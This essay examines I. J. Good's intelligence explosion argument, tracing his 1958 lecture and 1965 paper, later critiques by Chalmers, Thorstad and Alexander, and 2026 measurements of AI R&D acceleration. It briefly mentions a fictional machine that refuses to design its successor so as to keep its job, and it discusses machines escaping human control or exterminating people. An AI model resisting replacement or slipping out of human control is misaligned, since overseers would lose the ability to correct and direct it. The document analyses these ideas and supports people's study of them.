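# I. J. Good's Intelligence Explosion Argument and the Ultraintelligent Machine

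## I. J. Good and the first version of the argument, 1958–1959

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John (I. J.) Good (1916–2009) argued that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. Researchers still cite the argument because AI companies are now trying to automate AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) builds a mathematical model on Good's argument, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls on governments to start preparing for one.

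*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits Good with introducing the idea of an intelligence explosion and notes that many researchers reject it. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) writes of having seen Good's 1965 paper cited only for a single paragraph.

That paragraph had a predecessor. In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed it the following June. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, talks mostly about nerve cells, but the last two pages contain the explosion, along with a price and a date that the famous paragraph lacks. (The 1965 paper also cites a book review of 1951 and an essay of 1962 as earlier statements.)

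### From codebreaking to computers

Good took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and on 27 May 1941 began work in Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Hut 8, led by Alan Turing, attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher. After nearly two years Good moved to a group under the mathematician Max Newman, which used statistics against "Fish", a family of German teleprinter ciphers. That work led to Colossus, an early electronic computer. In 1947 Newman brought Good to the University of Manchester, where Newman and Turing were working on one of the first computers to hold its program in its own memory. Good returned to secret work in 1948, at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and stayed until 1959. By the time of the IBM lecture, about fifteen years had passed since he watched an electronic machine take over part of a job that used to need clever people, and he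 could not talk about it. From 1964 he had a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and in 1967 he left for Virginia Tech, where he spent the rest of his career.

The codebreaking was largely a matter of adding up faint clues. German operators had to pad their message indicators with dummy letters, for instance, and Good wondered whether they picked the letters at random. They did not; they had favourites. A bias like that settles nothing alone, but it shifts the odds, and Good's name for the size of the shift was weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation E is under one hypothesis, H, than under its rival:

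W = log [ P(E given H) / P(E given the rival) ]

Suppose a codebreaker has guessed a machine setting, and a certain letter is twice as probable at a certain place if the guess is right as if it is wrong. Seeing that letter doubles the odds that the guess is right. Logarithms let the codebreaker add up clues instead of multiplying the odds, so this one adds log 2, or about 0.3 in base 10. Ten independent clues of the same strength add up to about 3, a factor of about a thousand, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against into roughly even odds. A clue that is twice as probable if the guess is wrong subtracts 0.3.

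### Neural networks and the perceptron

Good began the lecture with the two ways to try to build an intelligent machine in 1958. One, which most researchers were following, was to analyse an intelligent activity, such as playing chess or proving theorems in geometry, and write a program for it. The other was to imitate the brain. Good pointed out that this might work even if nobody understood intelligence, since it may be possible to copy a structure without understanding it.

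An artificial neural network is an attempt to copy the brain. It is a machine or program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections. The units are loosely modelled on neurons, nerve cells that receive signals that excite or inhibit them and fire when the excitation exceeds the inhibition by some threshold. Good put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion.

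The perceptron, designed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, was the best-publicised network of the day. A picture falls on a grid of sensory points, each either on or off. Random connections carry these signals to a middle layer of "association units". Each association unit counts its active positive connections, x, subtracts its active negative ones, y, and multiplies the result by its own value, v, to give an output of (x − y)v. The outputs go to response units, one for each possible answer. In training, the experimenter chooses which response unit sends back a reinforcement, which raises v in the association units that feed it. A unit with five active positive connections, two active negative ones and a v of 1 has an output of 3. If reinforcement raises v to 1.5, the same picture produces an output of 4.5, which makes the machine more likely to give that answer next time. The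 hope was that after training on enough squares and circles, the machine would sort new ones correctly without being told what a square is.

Good was not very impressed with the results so far. He found it hard to tell from the publications what perceptrons had done. They seemed able to tell a shape in the left half of the grid from one in the right half, and there was "a rumour" that they could tell squares from circles. If the rumour was true, Good thought it was because a machine that had been shown enough squares would find that any new one covered much the same area as an old one. The mathematics was in a worse state. Good had heard at second hand that Rosenblatt, at a symposium the month before, had said his new theorems replaced the old ones and were also incorrect. Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions began with a good name, which had brought publicity and a grant of $100,000.

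Good still wanted the work to continue, partly because of the random wiring. He argued that a large enough random network will contain every smaller network the machine could ever need, whereas a designer who plans the connections may unknowingly rule out the useful ones.

Another passage, on learning, comes nearer to the explosion. For Good, an organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. But the method of making those changes is also a procedure (Good called it type II), which experience can improve too, and so on upwards. He also imagined a machine that rewards itself whenever it finds a better way to classify its experiences, and so improves with no outside teacher. The machine would need some way to recognise "better", and Good, a statistician, proposed giving each hypothesis an initial probability based on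 how simple and convincing it is, then revising that probability as evidence comes in. Oddly, he never connected this kind of self-improvement to the explosion at the end of the lecture, where one machine designs another.

### Twenty years and a hundred million dollars

Good made the forecast while asking how much money artificial brains deserved, which depends on the chance of success. He guessed that "a really useful" one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1988. The guess applies only if someone builds such a brain within 100 years, which Good thought was "odds on", or more likely than not.

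Good was optimistic partly because he thought that in ten years electronic units might be small, cheap, more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast. He also thought engineers could avoid some of evolution's waste, since it had produced the brain blindly and they could select with some intelligence. Researchers could also examine conscious thought by introspection, which doesn't help anyone trying to make life out of chemicals. His reasons for doubt were the number of neurons in the cortex and the long time and wide area over which evolution had worked.

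The two parts of the forecast fit together oddly. If the brain arrives within a century, it probably arrives in the first thirty years, and hardly any probability seems left for the seventy years after that. Good gave no reason why a failure by 1988 should make success by 2058 so unlikely, though perhaps this criticism is unfair, since he did not say how much probability the 1972–1988 range was meant to hold. No such machine had arrived by the end of 1988, but the looser forecast of a century has done much better. It still has 32 years to run, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

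Good argued that once there was a machine that was "good enough", say at a cost of $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines, and nobody would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

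The $100 million was a thousand times Rosenblatt's grant, and is roughly a billion dollars in today's money. Good did not explain where the figure came from, and his word "say" suggests he picked it to give a sense of scale.

"Good enough" is vague, but it seems to require less than the 1965 paper does. In that paper, Good starts from an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. In the lecture, the machine only has to be good enough at designing machines, and it could be very bad at other things, such as poetry or diplomacy. This weaker requirement is closer to what worries people now. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has clear measures of success.

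The word "clearly" is harder to defend. If each machine designs a better one, the improvements can slow down as easily as they can speed up. The lecture has no argument about how large each improvement will be or how long each round will take. Good also didn't explain how to give a machine the aim of serving people. In 1965 he turned to a different safeguard, the condition that the machine be docile.

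### Critical size

In his last paragraph, Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was somewhere near a "critical size". The phrase comes from nuclear physics, where it means the size above which a lump of fissile uranium can explode. If Good was right, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones. Society would get no practice in living with machines below the critical size, because nobody would have much use for them, and machines above it would design their own successors.

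This was why Good valued the other branch of the field, simulating intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers. He expected it to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain how, but presumably programs for draughts, chess or geometry would do a little of what a brain does long before anyone could build a whole one, so machine abilities would arrive gradually and people could get used to them. Good wanted more of this research sooner to make the final jump smaller, which is an unusual reason to fund it.

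The premise about usefulness turned out to be wrong, because machines well short of anything Good would have called critical have been useful and have improved by degrees. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in AI research in 2023 and now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. They describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. So the long transition that Good hoped for has, in a sense, happened, and neural networks themselves brought about much of it.

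That does not rule out a threshold, though. Chan and colleagues also describe one, but theirs concerns acceleration. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small to trigger an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. A machine can be useful for years before reaching that threshold, and the transition after it could still be short. Like Good, they worry about adaptation, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking and governments would have to prepare beforehand.

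### What Turing, von Neumann and McCulloch had already said

Hardly any part of Good's argument was new by itself. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name lukeprog, gives a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, several of which predate Good's lecture.

Turing had reached the alarming conclusion seven years earlier. He gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester on which Max Newman was a regular panellist. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. But Turing's machines improve by learning, not by designing their successors, so the talk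 lacks the feedback loop that makes Good's version an explosion.

The mathematician John von Neumann had described something very like the loop. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which lukeprog also quotes, he said that the apparent rule that a machine can build only something simpler than itself holds only below "a critical size". Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch took this up. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch (1952) described a machine that gathers parts from its surroundings, assembles a copy of itself and copies its program into it. Since such a machine can learn, he wrote, it could also make machines better adapted to their environment than it is. He then suggested that human beings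 are themselves the product of such a line of robots, going back to "the primordial slime", but did not ask where the process might lead.

Von Neumann is also associated with the word "singularity", which later writers applied to the intelligence explosion. The association comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam does not make clear which of them put it that way. The conversation was about technology and human life in general, and the passage does not mention machines that design machines.

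Good's contribution in 1958 was to treat building better machines as a job that people could hand to a machine once it was good enough. His machine improves its successor on purpose, as an engineer would, whereas von Neumann's automata and McCulloch's robots improve over generations, much as animals do. In the same lecture, Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind". He also considered how this repeated improvement would affect people, including the chance that it would kill them all, and named the aim the machines would need. It is unclear how much he owed to von Neumann. Both men wrote of a "critical size" and of an explosion, but the lecture's references include only one work by von Neumann, a paper in the collection *Automata Studies* that Good cites on how to get reliable results from unreliable parts.

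## The 1965 argument, step by step

Good's famous paragraph grew out of two talks, one in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one to a meeting of electrical engineers the following January. The argument takes up only three sentences. Split into steps, what Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote comes to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
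2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

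The definition is harmless, and few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect. The first doubtful step is the claim that the machine could design "better" machines. Good also changed the "clearly" of his IBM lecture to "unquestionably" without adding an argument to justify it. Part of the conclusion is true by definition, because a machine that far surpasses every person has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. The explosion should add that the gap will keep growing, and quickly.

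Good considered the possibility that a machine might refuse to design a better one, as happened in a science fiction story where the machine didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price, and Bowden's objection did not address that kind of machine.

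In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a reason to side with Good. He calls a method of making intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce something more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible, but Chalmers points out that sexual reproduction, Bowden's usual method, is not, because having better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies.

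The factor of two is much harder to defend, and Good gave no reason for it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. If intelligence follows that pattern, doubling the cost would improve a machine only modestly, not take it from average to far beyond the best. But even if Good's factor was too low by a factor of a thousand, Bowden's objection would fail if the better machine were worth enough.

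### From better designers to an explosion

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but organisations design computers. A machine could be smarter than each engineer at a chip company and still get less done than all of them together. The obvious solution is to copy the machine. Good imagined a huge apparatus of artificial neurons, so each copy would have been very expensive, whereas a program can run on as many computers as its owner can afford.

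*Rebooting the Singularity*, a forum post about a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, prompted a debate about how much the copies would add to research. The paper assumes by default that research effort grows in proportion to computing power. One reader objected that a company staffed by copies of a single talented engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots. The co-author replied that copies can retrain and have new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader granted that the first few copies would add about as much as the original, so the disagreement is about large numbers of copies.

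A machine that designs better than people also might not be able to design something better than itself. Suppose people have just built the best machine they could ever design, and it has an ability of 100. It might design machines faster and more cheaply than people do, but never one with an ability above 100. Chalmers avoids this problem by taking "better at designing" to mean able to design better machines than the other designer ever could. A machine that is better at designing than people can then design something better than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself. That seems right if people, including teams, really are worse designers in this sense, but it doesn't show how much better the next machine would be or how soon it would be built.

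### Returns to research

Here is an illustration, which is not Good's own model. The first machine has an ability of 1, and each machine designs the next.

| Machine designed | Ability doubles, each round takes half as long | Ability doubles, each round takes 12 months | Gains shrink (100%, 50%, 25%...), each round takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 at month 12 | 2 at month 12 | 2 at month 12 |
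| 2nd | 4 at month 18 | 4 at month 24 | 3 at month 24 |
| 3rd | 8 at month 21 | 8 at month 36 | 3.75 at month 36 |
| 4th | 16 at month 22.5 | 16 at month 48 | 4.2 at month 48 |
| 10th | 1,024 at month 23.98 | 1,024 at month 120 | 4.76 at month 120 |

All of these cases fit Good's wording, since every machine designs a better one. If the rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, their total never exceeds 24 months, and ability passes any given limit before then. The tenth machine arrives about 17 hours before the 24-month mark. If every round takes 12 months, growth is exponential, which is fast, but ability stays finite at any given time. If the gains shrink, ability never passes about 4.8, even if the machines follow one another instantly.

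Physical limits would eventually stop the runaway case. Hutter (2012) accepts this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* but argues that today's computers are so far from those limits that the result could still look much like a true singularity. Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If everything in a simulated society sped up equally, its members would notice no change, but people outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening.

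Which column applies depends on returns to research, or how much further improvement a given increase in research ability or effort yields. The length of a round can be treated as the difficulty of the next doubling divided by the designer's ability. If the next doubling is no harder than the last, a designer who is twice as able needs half the time. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, and every round takes 12 months. If each doubling is only 50% harder, the rounds take 12, 9 and 6.75 months and so on, and growth still runs away within 48 months. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if difficulty rises at least as fast as ability.

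Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a similar point with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement. If the machine works on itself, O rises with I. Benthall shows that intelligence then grows exponentially if R stays constant, but growth ends up linear if R also rises linearly with I. Benthall expects high resistance because much of intelligence is prediction, and better prediction needs better data, which a machine can't get just by rewriting its own code. This is a good reason to expect slower rounds of improvement, since experiments take time, but it doesn't show how much slower.

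Researchers often express returns as a single number, r, which is how many times ability doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If AI does all the research, and research effort rises in step with its ability, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last when r is above 1 and more time when r is below 1. Estimates of r are poor. In the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reader questioned a figure of 1.51 for linear programming, a type of optimisation problem, and read the original source as giving 1.08. The co-author also agreed that the lower end of one 90% interval was wrong by a factor of ten, and that the interval should run from 0.82 to 2.42. At the low end, each doubling of ability would take about 16% longer than the last, and at the high end about a third less time. Because the interval includes both possibilities, it gives little support to Good's claim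 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers rebuilds Good's argument around three levels of machine: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person; AI+, which is more intelligent than any person; and AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Good's reasoning supports only the last step, from AI+ to AI++.

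That step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that this might fail if a 10% increase led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then end up only about 21% more intelligent than the first one's designer. Intelligence also has no natural unit, so if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. But the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, for enough generations to reach AI++.

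Chalmers's evidence for it is thin. He suggests that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and a single example cannot establish a law that must hold for a hundred generations of machines.

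Thorstad begins his own case with the claim that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites computer chips, which kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so the industry needed far more labour and money to keep up the pace.

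The chip figures damage Good's argument less than they seem to. At that pace, chip capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort means that each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. If the chips had been doing the research, and doubling their capacity had doubled the research they did, each round would have taken a little over half as long as the last. Thorstad can reply that doubling capacity does not double research. Chips improved 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the assumption by arguing that extra computing power can go into more researchers working on many tasks at once, instead of a better answer to one task. The main disagreement is about how well computing power turns into research.

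Thorstad's other main worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made as fast as you like but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be running experiments, building chip factories or generating electricity. This would limit an explosion, but ten years of progress in one year would still be a shock. Chalmers argues that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

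Thorstad is most convincing when he asks for evidence that fast growth will last. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

### A theorem about machines that design machines

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) presents a mathematical objection to the argument. Alexander imagines machines that only list truths, forever, and measures their intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A computer program can represent each ordinal involved, and a machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose program it knows to be valid.

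Suppose that machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B never accepts a falsehood. A can write a program that prints every ordinal program B will ever accept. Since A knows that these are all valid, it knows that the new program is valid too, and this program stands for an ordinal larger than any that B knows. A is therefore more intelligent than B. A designer presumably knows the code and the truthfulness of what it designs, so on these assumptions a machine can only design machines less intelligent than itself. Even if one rejects the measure, such a chain of designers cannot go on forever.

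Alexander suggests that two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not apply, and the third machine could be more intelligent than both.

A more basic reply is that the measure ignores time. A programmer who knows a chess program's code could work out all its moves by hand, given unlimited time, but the program still wins the game. Good's argument is about what machines can do in months or years. The assumption about truthfulness is also very strong, because engineers usually test a learning system rather than prove that everything it will come to believe is true. Alexander concludes only that an explosion is not inevitable.

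### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record held "exactly zero instances" of what Good had described. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people had come up with every major new design. This is weaker evidence against Good than it sounds, because his explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine and none existed to test his claim.

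El Louadi's figures on returns are more relevant. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, whether or not returns are diminishing.

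A better measurement came a year later, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

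This undercuts El Louadi's picture of progress without acceleration, but it supports a weaker claim than Good's. METR measured how fast a company of people and AI systems improves its models on well-specified tasks. It did not observe a machine designing a better one by itself. An explosion also requires the pace to keep rising, whereas progress that doubles its pace once may continue at the new pace, as if the rounds in the illustration above went from 12 months to 6 and stayed there.

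Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR looked for bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and found none. The article also gives a simple extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without people) less than a year away, but this assumes that returns will hold up, which is the point in dispute. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

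## The machine Good expected, and the advice on "2001: A Space Odyssey"

Most of the 1965 paper, which runs to more than fifty pages, is about how to build the machine that would start the explosion. Good had a definite picture of the machine, a theory of how it would think and a rough idea of what it would be worth, but he offered no blueprint.

### A neural network with a computer attached

The main part of the machine is a very large artificial neural network. It controls an ordinary computer, used for calculations that follow exact rules, and has a large but slow information store. Good thought the computer and the store would add little to the total cost.

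Good argued for a network because of speed. He still expected electronics to be about a million times as fast as neurons, but the cortex's five billion neurons can work at the same time, while a computer of 1964 did roughly one thing at a time. By a crude count, the brain is still ahead by a factor of 5,000. So the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", Good's word for having a very large number of parts working at once. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may need a lot of duplication that a machine with reliable parts could do without.

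Each neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections, which would be very hard to reproduce with wires. Good suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny short-range radios instead. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger.

Good expected the machine to start out knowing very little. A human instructor would teach it much as people teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. It would help if the machine had eyes, a sense of touch and artificial limbs, so that it and the instructor could deal with the same objects. It would need ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good also suspected that scientific imagination depends on something more like everyday language than formal logic.

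In Good's scheme, reinforcement changes the strength of connections, each of which has a limited set of possible levels. When a connection helps to make a neuron fire, or to stop one from firing, it has a small chance of moving up a level. When it goes unused for a while, it has a small chance of moving down. Strong connections are less likely to move up and more likely to move down, so the connections don't all end up at full strength.

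The chances have to be small because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful. If the chance of moving up is 1 in 100, a single connection needs about 100 successes to move up one notch. But if a million connections help produce the right answer, about 10,000 of them move up each time, so the network can learn something from one lesson while most of its connections stay as they were.

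### How one thought leads to the next

Good took his theory of thinking from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a single idea, such as a word, corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together. An assembly stays active for about half a second and suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex, so only one can dominate at a time. Good guessed that each assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex, or about 170 million neurons, and that every neuron belongs to a great many assemblies.

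Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, several of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without the person being conscious of them. About twenty assemblies can occur in that time, so traces of roughly the last twenty thoughts are active at any moment.

These traces help determine the next thought. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, so subassemblies still active from recent thoughts partly activate other assemblies. What the person sees and hears adds to this activation, and the assembly with the highest total fires next. An assembly can fire without all of its subassemblies being active, which is why a practised reader can skip some of the print.

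Something also has to keep activity under control. The psychologist Peter Milner had pointed out that if neurons only excite one another, activity will spread until the whole cortex is one assembly. Good proposed that a region deeper in the brain stimulates the cortex when it is too quiet and damps it down when it is too active.

Good's best example is reciting pi, which the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer could do to several hundred digits. The reciter can't work out the next digit from the current one alone, because in 3.14159265358 the digit 5 is followed first by 9, then by 3 and then by 8. But the last six digits determine the next one, as long as no run of six occurs twice in the part the reciter has learned. For instance, 415926 is followed by 5.

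But the brain must also keep track of the order of those six digits. Good supposed that each digit has its own assembly, with subassemblies that last for different lengths of time. One subassembly dies out at each step, so what remains of a 4 from six digits ago differs from what remains of a 4 that has just occurred. The surviving subassemblies indicate which digits came before and how long ago, and that combination sets off the assembly for 5. A repeated digit would presumably make this record less clear by restarting its own subassemblies, but the other digits would usually be enough.

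Good also used the theory to explain dreams, flashes of inspiration and the way thoughts go round in circles when people are sleepy. These after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence for the theory, which Good called speculative. The pi example does suggest a measurement. If the reciter goes too slowly, the traces should die out before they are needed, so the slowest possible speed would show how long subassemblies last.

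### Why the machine would need meanings

People often remember what someone told them but forget the wording. Good thought that the brain does this to save space, and that the machine would have to do the same.

If there are 100 ways to word any proposition, a brain that stored the meaning once, instead of every wording separately, would reduce what it stores by a factor of 100. The saving on links between propositions is much larger. If "the ferry is late" reminds someone that "we will miss the train", a brain that stored only wordings would need 10,000 links, one from each of the 100 wordings of the first proposition to each of the 100 wordings of the second, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. Good admitted that 100 was a pure guess, but even with only ten wordings, the number of links would fall by a factor of 100.

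Counting which words occur together would not be enough to give the machine meanings. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs, and Good thought that no practical sample of language would be large enough to measure them all. Yet someone who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can tell that they are related, because "bus" and "fare" are related and ferries are like buses. Good wanted the network to form groups such as "vehicle" for itself, based on which words occur together. If it could, engineers would not have to solve the philosophical problem of meaning before building the machine.

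### What the machine was worth

Good priced an artificial neuron at ten dollars, so a hundred billion dollars would buy ten billion neurons, twice as many as in the human cortex by his count. (He had read that a whale has three times as many neurons as a person, and wondered whether some whales were ultraintelligent.) The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the whole human brain at 86 billion neurons, which would have cost $860 billion at Good's price.

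Good measured the machine's value in keynes, a unit he based on the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million keynes because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. That is £100,000 trillion, more than ten thousand times the world's annual output at the time.

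Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. The break-even chance of success is the cost divided by the value:

0.001 keynes / 1,000,000 keynes = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The online transcription of the paper gives the chance as "108", with a note to check the superscript. A chance can't be greater than 1, so the transcription is probably missing a minus sign, but even 10⁻⁸ would be ten times the figure calculated from Good's numbers.

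One in a billion is a very low threshold, perhaps too low to be useful. If the prize is large enough, almost any far-fetched scheme is worth £100 million, so the calculation doesn't help anyone choose between them. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was $280 million, which would also have bought only 28 million neurons at ten dollars each, or about half a percent of the cortex. Good thought a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion, but at the same price even a billion components would have cost about 36 times the money he expected.

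Good also said that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, because the human race might become redundant, but left this out of the sum. Let s be the chance of success and p the chance that a successful machine turns out well. G is the gain if it does, L is the loss if it doesn't, and C is the cost. The project is worth the money only if

s × [pG − (1 − p)L] > C

Suppose the gain and the loss are both a million keynes. If p is 60%, the expected value of a successful machine falls to 200,000 keynes, and the break-even chance of success rises to only five in a billion. If p is 50%, the expected value is zero, and no chance of success is high enough. If p is 40%, a higher chance of success makes the project a worse idea. If the loss is ten times the gain, p has to be above 91%. Whether to build the machine therefore depends much more on p than on s, and Good gave no figure for p.

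The size of the loss depends on what would happen without the machine. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If that is right, people are likely to die out without one, so a bad machine would cause a smaller loss. Good gave hardly any argument for the claim, but the Cuban missile crisis may have influenced it, since he gave the first of the talks behind the paper that month.

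### How the forecasts turned out

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. None had arrived by 2026, though AI systems now outdo experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but not all. The forecast looks rash even compared with the one in the IBM lecture, because it allowed only about twelve years beyond 1988 for a machine that was much harder to build.

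Good's design has held up much better. For decades after 1965, most AI researchers preferred to write explicit rules, but today's leading systems are very large neural networks, which are ultraparallel. Good thought a machine would need millions of units working at once to compete with the brain's powers of recall. A modern AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units, and data centres link tens of thousands of these chips. As Good said the machine would, the systems use ordinary language fluently, translate it, and write prose and poetry at high speed. They also call on ordinary programs and search engines, much like the computer and information store in Good's plan. Good's prediction about the first ultraintelligent machine was a sound one to make in 1965, but it remains untested because no current system is ultraintelligent.

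Modern neural networks don't use radio links. A connection is a number in a computer's memory, so nobody has to build it, and a neuron costs a tiny fraction of ten dollars. Good had pictured the network and the computer as separate machines, but now the network is a program that runs on the computer.

Language models are also trained differently from the machine Good expected. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, and reinforcement usually comes later. Training adjusts the connections by tiny calculated amounts, whereas Good would have changed a few of them at random. The small steps address Good's worry that the connection strengths would change too fast.

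Good also got the order of progress wrong. He expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape, because a baby's first familiarity with the world seemed to him more remarkable than anything it learns later. But AI systems became fluent in language while robots were still clumsy at things any ape can do. This may support Good's view that the early skills are harder, but he didn't foresee how far a machine could get in language without them.

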